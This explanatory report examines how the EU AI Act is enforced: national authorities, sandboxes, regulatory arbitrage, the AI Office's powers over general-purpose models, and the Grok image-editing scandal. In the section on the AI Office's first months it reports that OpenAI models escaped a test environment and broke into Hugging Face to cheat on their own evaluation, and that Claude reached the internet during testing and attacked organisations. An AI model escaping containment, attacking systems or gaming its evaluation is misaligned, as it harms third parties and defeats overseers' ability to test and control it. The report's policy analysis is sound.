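Still, a measure can spread to other states only if an authority first opens a case. The European AI Board, in which every state has a representative, cannot force an authority to act, because its role is advisory. *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026), notes researchers' concern that the mainly national design could lead to uneven enforcement. In November 2026 the Board's members compared their experience of market surveillance and sandboxes, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

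National supervision has one large exception. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, is now also the only supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A national authority that suspects a breach in one of these systems can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. If the Porto company replaced its own model with a supplier's, its supervision could in principle move from the AI Office to national authorities, but few firms would make such an expensive change for that reason alone.

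### National authorities, their powers and their fines

States had until 2 August 2025 to appoint a notifying authority for certifiers and a market surveillance authority for products on sale. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey carried out a week before the deadline, found most of them behind schedule. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a reference site on the Act, counted nine states with both authorities on 17 June 2026:

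| Status in June 2026 | States |
|---|---|
| Both authorities designated (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| Only draft laws, announcements or one authority (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither authority designated (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

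Three of the Porto company's five markets, Ireland, Finland and Lithuania, had both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. Portugal had announced only a market surveillance authority, and Greece had appointed neither. A Greek spectator would therefore have depended on another state to start a case.

Other counts give a different impression because they measure different things. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) lists 72 bodies in 30 European countries as of September, including 41 market surveillance authorities and 28 notifying authorities. Some countries have several notifying authorities, so the total of 28 doesn't mean that nearly every country has one. The Future of Life Institute records five in Slovenia, four in Finland and four in Ireland. Cabas Arráiz also classes Austria and Belgium as having a centralised model, although neither had formally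 appointed its authorities by June. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* reports that states had notified far more authorities to the Commission. CMS expects the final list to include regulators of banks, insurers, police and courts.

A country may also designate an authority before that authority is operating. According to the institute, a Danish law had designated the country's authorities from August 2025. Yet *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), an August article in the Danish newspaper B.T., reported that Denmark had still not appointed a national supervisor and that people had no way to file complaints. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the newspaper meant that the system was not yet running.

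The gaps already matter, even though the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Act has banned some uses, such as emotion recognition at work, since February 2025, and national authorities enforce most of those bans. The Commission can take a state to court for failing to appoint an authority, but the process is slow.

Once they exist, the authorities have considerable powers on paper. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists remote monitoring, access to a provider's documents, data sets and source code, joint investigations with the Commission, and fines. Anyone may complain to them. The Act obliges states to give their authorities adequate staff and to report to the Commission on resources every two years, but no comparison of staff numbers seems to be public. Staff numbers alone would not show how strict an authority is, because training and experience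 also affect strictness, as they did among American bank examiners.

The Act caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaching the high-risk requirements, and at €35 million or 7% for a banned practice, whichever figure is higher in each case. For small firms the cap is the lower figure, so the Porto company, with €20 million in sales, could be fined at most €600,000 for breaching the high-risk rules. Within these limits, each state writes its own penalty rules, decides how far to fine public bodies, and may leave fining to its courts. Cullen International (2026), a research firm, found in April 2026 that only Denmark, Finland and Italy among 19 countries surveyed had a national AI law in force, while nine others had proposals. A state without penalty rules may be able to order a product off the market but unable to fine the company that sold it.

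### Choosing where to test

Before it sells anything, the Porto company could test its software in a regulatory sandbox under an authority's supervision. Every member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than planned, and may share one with its neighbours.

*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* raised the argument in 2025 that developers will shop for lenient sandboxes because of the benefits of taking part. A firm that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaching the Act during the test. When it leaves, it gets a report that market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take into account favourably. Other states must give participation the same legal effect as it has at home. A lenient authority's report could therefore help the Porto company with a Finnish inspector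 who never saw the tests. Governments that want start-ups also have a reason to make their sandboxes attractive.

The Act has several safeguards against this. A sandbox does not issue certificates, so the company would still have to pass its conformity assessment. The company also remains liable for harm to third parties, and the authority can stop a test if it finds a serious risk that cannot be reduced. The Commission must adopt common rules on who may join sandboxes and how they operate, and the 2026 amendments extended these rules to sandbox governance. The AI Office may also open an EU-wide sandbox for systems it supervises, which removes the choice of country for firms that use it.

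These safeguards should limit the benefit of choosing a lenient sandbox if certifiers check the exit report's claims, though a certifier short of time might rely on the report more heavily. People in the country that ran a careless test would be the most exposed to it, so a lenient state would bear more of the risk itself than a state with a lenient device certifier does.

Member states have more freedom over tests outside sandboxes. Since 2026 they may write their own frameworks for real-world trials of AI in cars, aircraft, trains and machinery. Each framework must require an agreed test plan, time limits and proper supervision. The state must notify the Commission before using the framework but does not need its approval. States can differ in how readily they agree to a test plan, so a developer of self-driving cars has a reason to compare them, although good roads, local partners and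 the weather may matter more.

### Which kinds of shopping are likely

No provider has yet had to meet the high-risk requirements, so any rating is a forecast from the rules and from other fields.

| Choice | Forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Classing a listed system as not high-risk | Likely | The provider decides first, at no cost, and few authorities can check |
| Launching before the deadline | Likely | One sale can secure a lasting exemption |
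| A lenient certifier for AI inside a certified product | Likely for a minority of makers | Makers already choose among the same certifiers |
| A lenient certifier for a biometric system | Unlikely | Few certifiers at first, and self-assessment once standards exist |
| A lenient sandbox or test site | Likely, with limited harm | Easy to do, but it does not replace certification |
| Moving headquarters for a softer authority | Unlikely | Every state where the product is on sale can act |
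| Staying out of strict states | Unlikely | The firm loses those customers |

A provider can misjudge its own system or hurry a launch in any state, so the two forms of arbitrage that look most tempting hardly depend on differences between countries. Uneven enforcement makes misjudgement safer for the provider, because an authority that has been proposed in a draft law but not yet set up will not ask for the provider's written reasons.

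Experience with medical devices is relevant to the part of the Act that uses notified bodies and a CE marking recognised across the EU. It fits most of the listed uses badly, because providers assess those systems themselves. The only outside check on them comes after the sale, when European authorities inspect few products.

Self-assessment is not obviously worse than assessment by a lenient certifier. A certifier as unreliable as the auditors whom Gujarat's factories chose and paid might add little except cost. But even a mediocre certifier might catch a fault that an honest provider had overlooked in its hiring software. The Act relies on customers, complaints and authorities to catch such mistakes. That could work for a system that visibly stops the wrong people at a gate, but a rejected job applicant usually can't tell that software made a mistake, and so may never complain.

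### AI in medical devices

Medical devices that contain AI are the closest match to the earlier evidence, because both device law and the AI Act apply to them. Most diagnostic software needs a notified body's assessment under device law, which also makes it high-risk under the AI Act. The notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the usual device procedure.

Device certifiers will need a further designation to assess AI. The 2026 amendments let existing device certifiers assess it without that designation for 18 months from 27 July 2026, if their authority has already checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the AI rules start to apply to products. Designation under the Medical Device Regulation took 1,041 days on average. At that pace, a certifier that applied on the last day would be designated in December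 2030, more than two years after the rules take effect. The real wait should be shorter, because the AI Act has no joint assessments and lets certifiers reuse documents from earlier designations. Still, Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some states are late in appointing the authorities that will designate certifiers. An early backlog could bring pressure to extend deadlines, as it did for devices.

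The Commission's December 2025 proposal to simplify device law would avoid this second designation by moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, they take effect only when the EU writes them into the law for that product. Lawmakers moved machinery to Section B in July 2026 and ordered the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law by 2 August 2028. They left medical devices in Section A for now.

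The change could make certifier shopping slightly harder, because most of device law's protections against it are stronger, but the same proposal may weaken some of them. Patients would depend on the Commission to write the AI requirements into device law in time. If the Commission were late, a certifier could, for instance, approve a diagnostic tool without checking whether its training data represented the patients it would be used on, unless device law already required that check. A deadline like the one for machinery would reduce this risk.

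Some of the duplication may disappear even if devices are not moved. By August 2027 the Commission must specify which AI Act requirements it can limit for products already covered by laws that give equal protection, provided the overall level of protection does not fall.

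## General-purpose AI models: one European regulator

The European Commission, through its AI Office, is the only enforcer of EU rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. A Finnish inspector can act against face-recognition software on sale in Finland, but not against the developer of the model behind a chatbot. A developer that moved its headquarters from Dublin to Lisbon would still be supervised by the same officials in Brussels. Their powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

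Developers can still influence which rules, if any, apply to a model, for example by withholding it from Europe or keeping it for internal use.

### Duties that depend on training compute

The AI Act takes the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough measure of its capability. The Act counts this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

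Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must document it, give information to authorities and to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that publish a model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which anyone can then use to run it) under an open licence are exempt from most of the documentation requirements.

At 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times as much, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents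 and protect the model from theft. The provider can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that it considers equally dangerous.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A model released in July 2025 therefore has two more years to comply than one released a month later, another case of arbitrage between dates.

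### The AI Office's powers

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the new powers as a series of steps. The AI Office can demand documents. If the documents leave questions open, or if its panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself and require access to it, including its source code. It can then order the provider to comply or reduce the risk and, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

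The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, and for Google's parent company, Alphabet, it would exceed €9 billion. Refusing a request for information can bring a fine by itself.

A separate regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, sets the procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, providers can see the file and respond in writing to preliminary findings. These rights protect companies from careless accusations but also take up a small staff's time.

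A provider can avoid a long case by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the case. The Irish regulator's private talks with companies about AI agents were similar, but those companies made only non-binding promises.

### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they would stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not published a summary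 of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

By then the Office also had two serious incidents to examine. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They did so to cheat on their own evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

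Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had warned in September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases".

By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that proceedings could begin that month or in January, but the Commission said it was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already called enforcement "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026).

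Four months without a formal case is not unusually slow. The Commission also took months to open its first cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and none of the early proceedings led to a fine within a year. Ireland spent more than six years on some of its privacy cases.

### How many people do the work

The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes an official who counted 145 staff in the AI Office, including 38 in the safety team and 34 in the compliance team. Agence Europe reports 40 people working on AI safety in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The counts probably differ because they were made on different dates and defined membership differently.

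Christoph cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the 2027 budget. If all 38 went to the safety and compliance teams, those teams would have 110 people, 50 short of the recommendation.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Dividing its 36 evaluators among five companies would give each company about seven, which could be enough to check its safety reports but hardly enough to repeat its tests.

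### Thin central enforcement or uneven national enforcement

A small central office can protect people better than a group of mostly stricter national authorities if companies can choose among those authorities. Suppose 24 national authorities would each discover a given breach 30% of the time and three lax ones 5% of the time (invented figures). The average is 27%, but a provider that picks a lax authority faces only 5%. A central office that discovers the breach 15% of the time is weaker than most of the national authorities, but it is three times as likely as a lax one to catch that provider.

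Providers that don't shop for a lenient regulator are less likely to be caught breaching the rules under the central office (15% instead of 27%). With these figures, the central office catches more breaches overall once about 55% of providers shop. The relevant share is the one among the largest developers, because they are few and have the most capable models. Many large technology companies already had their European headquarters in Ireland, so a one-stop shop could have placed most large models under one national authority even without deliberate shopping.

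The comparison also depends on national authorities being able to do the work. If the 36 evaluators were spread across 27 states, each state would have one or two, so few national authorities could examine a frontier model at all. Many were late even in setting up supervision of ordinary AI products. Christoph also argues that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that has slowed privacy cases.

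Central enforcement leaves nobody able to correct a lenient decision. Other authorities got Ireland's proposed fine for WhatsApp raised, but no institution can make the Commission raise a fine or open a case against a model provider. Whistleblowers and companies that build on a model can report breaches, and the scientific panel can issue alerts, but the Commission decides how to respond.

The European Commission may also have political reasons to hold back. Soares reports that after it fined Google €890 million under a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price". Uuk summarises a *New York Times* investigation that found the commissioners undecided about stricter regulation because of the economic and geopolitical harm it might cause. A lead authority in a small member state that depends on American employers might face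 even more pressure. In the United States, by comparison, federal bank examiners, who were less tied to local economies, were stricter than state examiners.

Central enforcement looks better for the most capable models, even with few staff. Adding people to one office is also easier than making 27 authorities equally strict, which device regulators had not achieved after more than a decade of reform.

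### The 2025 paper on ways around the Act

Providers can't choose a lenient enforcer for their models, but they can try to reduce their duties. *Red Teaming AI Policy* calls this "avoision", a word for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. The 2025 paper counts only conduct that keeps to the letter of the Act, works against its purpose and saves the firm money. It sorts such conduct into three tiers and illustrates them with older cases:

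- A firm can stay outside the Act's scope. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to get similar plants that the law did not cover.
- It can claim an exemption. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research.
- It can fit its product into a lighter category. Chrysler designed a car whose dimensions put it among "light trucks" under American environmental rules.

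For AI, the paper suggests adding a "human veneer", a person who formally makes the decision while the software only gives advice, and then arguing that the software is not an AI system because it lacks autonomy. This argument looks weak, because the Act's definition includes systems that generate recommendations. A human reviewer is more useful to a firm trying to avoid the high-risk category.

The paper's forecasts rest mostly on analogies because little avoidance of the Act had been documented at the time. It cites estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models. That could influence a small firm, but a developer that spends hundreds of millions on one model has more to fear from delay, disclosure and fines.

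### Signing the code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, and providers can use it to show they meet their duties. It has one chapter each on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In July 2025 it called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. Meta refused to sign that month, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

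A provider that refuses to sign the code has the same duties as before and must show compliance another way. According to Christoph, the Commission's guidelines warn non-signatories to expect more requests for information and more detailed ones. Meta therefore seems to have accepted closer supervision in return for more freedom over how it complies, which is the opposite of seeking leniency. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the Commission treats Meta more strictly. Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the companies that received the first security requests.

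### Withheld and delayed launches

Several large companies have kept AI products out of Europe for a time, and they usually gave a reason.

| Announced | Product | What happened | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Google's chatbot Bard | Launched in the EU in July 2023, after a postponement | Google wanted to consult regulators and experts first |
| June 2024 | Meta's AI assistant | Arrived in March 2025 | Ireland's regulator had asked Meta not to train on Europeans' posts yet, and Meta said the assistant would be second-rate without them |
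| June 2024 | Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025 | EU competition rules could force Apple to weaken privacy and security |
| July 2024 | Meta's Llama models that handle images | Meta's licence shut out developers based in the EU | The "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" |

These companies complained about privacy and competition law, not the AI Act's duties for models, which had not begun. Apple's conduct fits its explanation, because it offered the same features on European Macs from October 2024, and the competition rules it complained about did not cover the Mac's operating system. Stated reasons can also be a form of lobbying, since users may blame the regulator when a company delays a popular product.

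Three of the four products reached Europe within a year, which suggests that the market was too valuable for developers to stay out of for long. There seems to be no public record of models that developers have withheld from the EU since the Act's duties began. The Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU when journalists asked in September 2026, according to Cornelißen.

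Withholding a product protects Europeans from a chatbot that mishandles their data, but it protects them much less from systemic risks. A model running in California can break into a computer in Paris whether or not Parisians can buy access to it. The Commission wanted to know whether the breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had affected organisations in the EU.

### Staying below the threshold

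A developer can avoid the extra duties by using less than 10^25 FLOP to train a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, and the research group Epoch AI estimated that training it took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold. DeepSeek presented this as a gain in efficiency, and no developer appears to have said that it limited a model to avoid the Act.

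Another route is to modify another company's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that does so normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a company could add nearly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, almost twice the threshold for systemic risk, without becoming a provider. The original provider would still have its own duties, but it might not know about the changes.

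The threshold is easy to check, which is its main advantage, but developers can also easily plan around it. The Commission can limit this problem by designating models below the threshold, but only if officials can recognise which of those models are dangerous.

### Testing and internal use

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to Constantin, lawyers told journalists in October that this puts the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents outside the Act's scope. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

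The Act's text gives some support to both readings. It requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks from development as well as from sale and use. But a model that has never been on the European market has no provider in the Act's sense, so the dispute may depend on whether the models were already on sale when they escaped. Stan calls one of OpenAI's two models its flagship, and if that model had already been released, the company could hardly describe the test as pre-release testing.

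A developer can also keep its strongest model for its own staff. The Act's preamble treats a model as not placed on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product to others and do not affect the rights of people in the EU. An American laboratory could use such a model for months to write code or do research without the Act's duties applying. Companies have other reasons to do this, such as secrecy and unfinished safety tests, and none appears to have cited the Act as a reason.

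This exemption fits ordinary software better than frontier AI. A prototype hip implant harms nobody while it stays in the laboratory, but OpenAI's models harmed another company when they escaped during a test.

### Open weights from abroad

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model for anyone to download. When Italy's data protection authority asked how the company's chatbot handled personal data, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered a block on the chatbot. Italians could still download the weights and run the model on their own computers.

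DeepSeek's answer would not work under the AI Act, because the Commission's guidelines count publishing a model for download as placing it on the market. R1 came out before August 2025, so DeepSeek has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance. After that, the Commission could order a withdrawal, but it could not delete copies that people had already made. It would also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets or customers in Europe. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there, unless their models are open and pose no systemic risk.

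Meta's licence excluded Europe, but a licence cannot stop Europeans from downloading the files. Meta's licence also still allowed Europeans to use products that companies elsewhere had built on the models. The exclusion cost European developers the chance to build on the models but left the public exposed to much the same risks.

### Where lawful choices become breaches

| Choice | Lawful if | A breach if |
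|---|---|---|
| Not signing the code, or signing part of it | The provider meets its duties another way | It does not meet them |
| Withholding or delaying a model | The model really stays off the EU market | The company supplies it there and ignores the duties |
| Staying below 10^25 FLOP | The provider counts all the training compute | It understates the compute or fails to notify the Commission |
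| Testing before release | The model is not yet on the market | Disputed if the model is already on sale |
| Internal use outside Europe | No product for others depends on it and it does not affect the rights of people in the EU | A service sold in the EU depends on it and the provider ignores the duties |
| Publishing weights from abroad | The provider meets the duties for open models | Europeans can download the model and the provider ignores those duties |
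| Ignoring a formal request for information | Never | Always |

A formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic would force the Commission to say how far the testing exemption extends, and either company could then ask the EU's courts to overrule it. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question about models that escape from a test. If the courts read the exemption broadly, a developer could lawfully avoid the Act's safety duties during testing, when a new model is least understood.

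## Grok's image editing in 2026: one product, many regulators

In January 2026, authorities in at least seven jurisdictions responded to the image-editing feature of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. People were using it to alter photographs of real women, and some children, so that they appeared nearly undressed. The company restricted some uses worldwide and others only where the images were illegal. The case therefore offers some evidence on whether a strict regulator protects people outside its own jurisdiction.

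### What the tool allowed

Grok is available on X, Musk's social network, through a public account that replies to users' posts and a private chat tool. xAI also offers it as a separate app and website. In August 2025, xAI added a "spicy mode" to the website that could produce nudity. On X, users could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly.

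*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, describes 20,000 images that the Grok account made between 25 December and 1 January, collected without filtering by content. About 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people were women. About 2% of the 20,000 showed people who appeared to be under 18, though not always in minimal clothing.

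Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, estimated in December that Grok was making about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute. DW, the German broadcaster, later reported three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, or at least 149 a minute. The gap probably reflects both the surge at the end of December and different definitions, since a sexualised image may show someone who consented or doesn't exist.

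### Who acted, and how quickly

On 28 December the Grok account posted an "apology" for sexualised images of two young girls. The table counts the days from then.

| Authority | First step | Days | Later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Opened an investigation on 2 January | 5 | |
| Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator | Contacted X on 5 January and demanded an explanation by 9 January | 8 | Opened a formal investigation on 12 January (day 15) |
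| European Commission | Ordered X on 8 January to keep its documents about Grok | 11 | Opened a formal investigation on 26 January (day 29) |
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January | 13 | Threatened a permanent ban |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok by 12 January | 15 at most | |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation on 14 January | 17 | Sent a cease-and-desist letter |

Only Indonesia and Malaysia stopped people from using the tool. Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called such images serious violations of human rights and asked X for an explanation, according to Bernama's *Indonesia Temporarily Blocks Access to Grok Over AI-Generated Deepfake Concerns* (2026). The European and Californian authorities first had to establish whether anyone had broken the law.

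Ofcom (2026) acted under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess the risk that people in Britain will see illegal content, take steps to prevent that, and remove such content quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, ask a court to have a site blocked.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission enforces those duties itself, although Ireland leads data protection cases against X. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), one question is whether X should have sent the Commission a risk report before adding Grok's features.

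In the United States, 35 state attorneys general asked xAI what it was doing to prevent such images, according to Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions*. On 19 January, Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) still described government intervention there as limited.

### What the company changed, and where

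Around 9 January, X limited image generation to paying subscribers. TechSpot (2026) reported that this stopped free users from asking the public Grok account for edits, but that they could still edit pictures on the desktop site or by long-pressing an image in the app.

On 14 January X announced two further measures, which DW quotes. The first stopped all users everywhere from using the Grok account to edit pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. The second was a geoblock that stopped the Grok account and the chat tool inside X from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

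X did not list those jurisdictions, according to Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026). TechSpot names the United Kingdom as one. Without a list, users and regulators could not tell whether Grok was refusing a request because of the law, or whether X had left a country out because it judged the images legal there. That judgement was often difficult. Britain and Sweden banned sharing intimate images without consent, but Britain was still extending its ban to making them. Lawyers told Reuters that the EU's AI Act had no provision on nude images of adults.

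The worldwide measure resembles the Brussels effect, in which a strict market's rule spreads because a company prefers to offer one version of its product everywhere. But it is impossible to say which authority set this standard, because by 14 January X faced two national blocks, several investigations and worldwide public anger, and California opened its investigation that day. Musk had at first laughed off the trend, so outside pressure probably influenced the decision.

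### Tests of the restrictions

AI Forensics found that the share of images in the Grok account's public replies showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. This happened before or just as X announced its measures, so the limit to paying users, or changes that X had not announced, must explain much of the fall.

Private use changed less. Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They told Grok that the people pictured had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carries the Reuters story, gives the results:

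| Dates | Requests | Sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

The lower share in the later test may mean that Grok had become stricter, but a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The figures are not broken down by country, so they don't show whether the British geoblock had any effect. The reporters did not ask for full nudity, so the test doesn't show how Grok handled the most clearly illegal requests.

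They also sent the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, all of which refused. Those companies faced the same British and American laws as xAI, so company policy made a larger difference than the law. According to internal documents reported in the press, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026) describes a test more directly relevant to the geoblock. On 26 January, a reporter in Britain asked Grok to show a consenting colleague in a transparent bikini. Grok produced the image both in the chat tool inside X and in the separate app. It did the same when the reporter used a VPN to make the connection appear to come from Belgium or the United States.

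The British result contradicts X's announcement, because the geoblock was supposed to cover the chat tool in Britain. The American result is consistent with a narrow reading of the announcement, since the worldwide measure mentioned only the public Grok account. CBS News used the VPN only to imitate users in other countries. A British user would not have needed one, because the geoblock did not stop the request. A VPN could probably have defeated a working geoblock, but there seems to be no count of how many people used one to reach Grok from Britain, Indonesia or Malaysia.

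### Why location is a poor test for this harm

Platforms can lawfully use geoblocking to keep a feature available in countries with lenient rules, and British law allows this. Ofcom says the Online Safety Act does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see.

Geoblocking works reasonably well when the user is the person at risk. If a chatbot gives Indonesians dangerous medical advice, blocking it in Indonesia protects them. But the victim of an altered photograph is the person in it. Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, said Grok had undressed her without her consent. A perfect Swedish geoblock would have stopped people in Sweden from making the picture, but a user in another country could still have made it and shown it to everyone outside Sweden. Indonesia's complete block of Grok had the same limitation.

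Blocking British users can also protect a website from Ofcom's strongest powers. In *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety explains that Ofcom can seek a court order against a site only while the site is breaking the law. A site that blocks British visitors is no longer in breach, though it could easily let them back in. Ofcom also cannot get an order against such a site over an unpaid fine, and it struggles to collect fines from foreign companies with no British assets. Ofcom suggested that Parliament allow pre-emptive orders and orders for unpaid fines.

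### Rules that covered X but not Grok's own app

A more important gap was between two versions of the same product. The DSA applied to X as a very large platform but not to the separate Grok app and website, so the Commission investigated only Grok's role on X. AI Forensics calls this "regulatory arbitrage" because harmful features remained on Grok's own website while pressure on X increased.

Britain had the same gap. On 3 February Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert, a regulation database. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act does not cover images a chatbot makes for one user in private.

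This was arbitrage between legal categories rather than countries, and it may not have been deliberate. xAI launched spicy mode on the website months before the scandal, so it did not move the feature there to escape an investigation, but it kept the more explicit version where platform law was weakest.

The European gap could close in two ways. The first is the DSA, which can reach a chatbot with enough European users. Uuk reports that the Commission has already designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under that law. The second is the AI Act's ban on "nudification", which took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against making child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes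 effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. The ban applies to AI systems as such, so it should cover Grok's own app as well as Grok on X. Because xAI builds Grok on its own model, the Commission's AI Office should supervise it.

### Where the cases stand

Eleven months after the scandal, neither of the two main European investigations has produced a decision. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open at its last update on 14 October. Ofcom had found that accounts without proof of age could sometimes see pornography on X, a problem unrelated to the Grok reports. After X fixed this, Ofcom set aside its questions about protecting children from pornography without reaching a conclusion, so that it could concentrate on illegal content. It had not issued a provisional notice, the step before a final decision.

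*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that the Commission's investigation had no outcome by 3 December. X has published three annual risk reports under the DSA, and none assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is part of X's service or closely related to it. If the Commission agrees, platforms will have less freedom to leave a risky feature out of their own assessments. Vergnolle also doubts that Europe needed a new ban when it had not yet enforced its existing rules.

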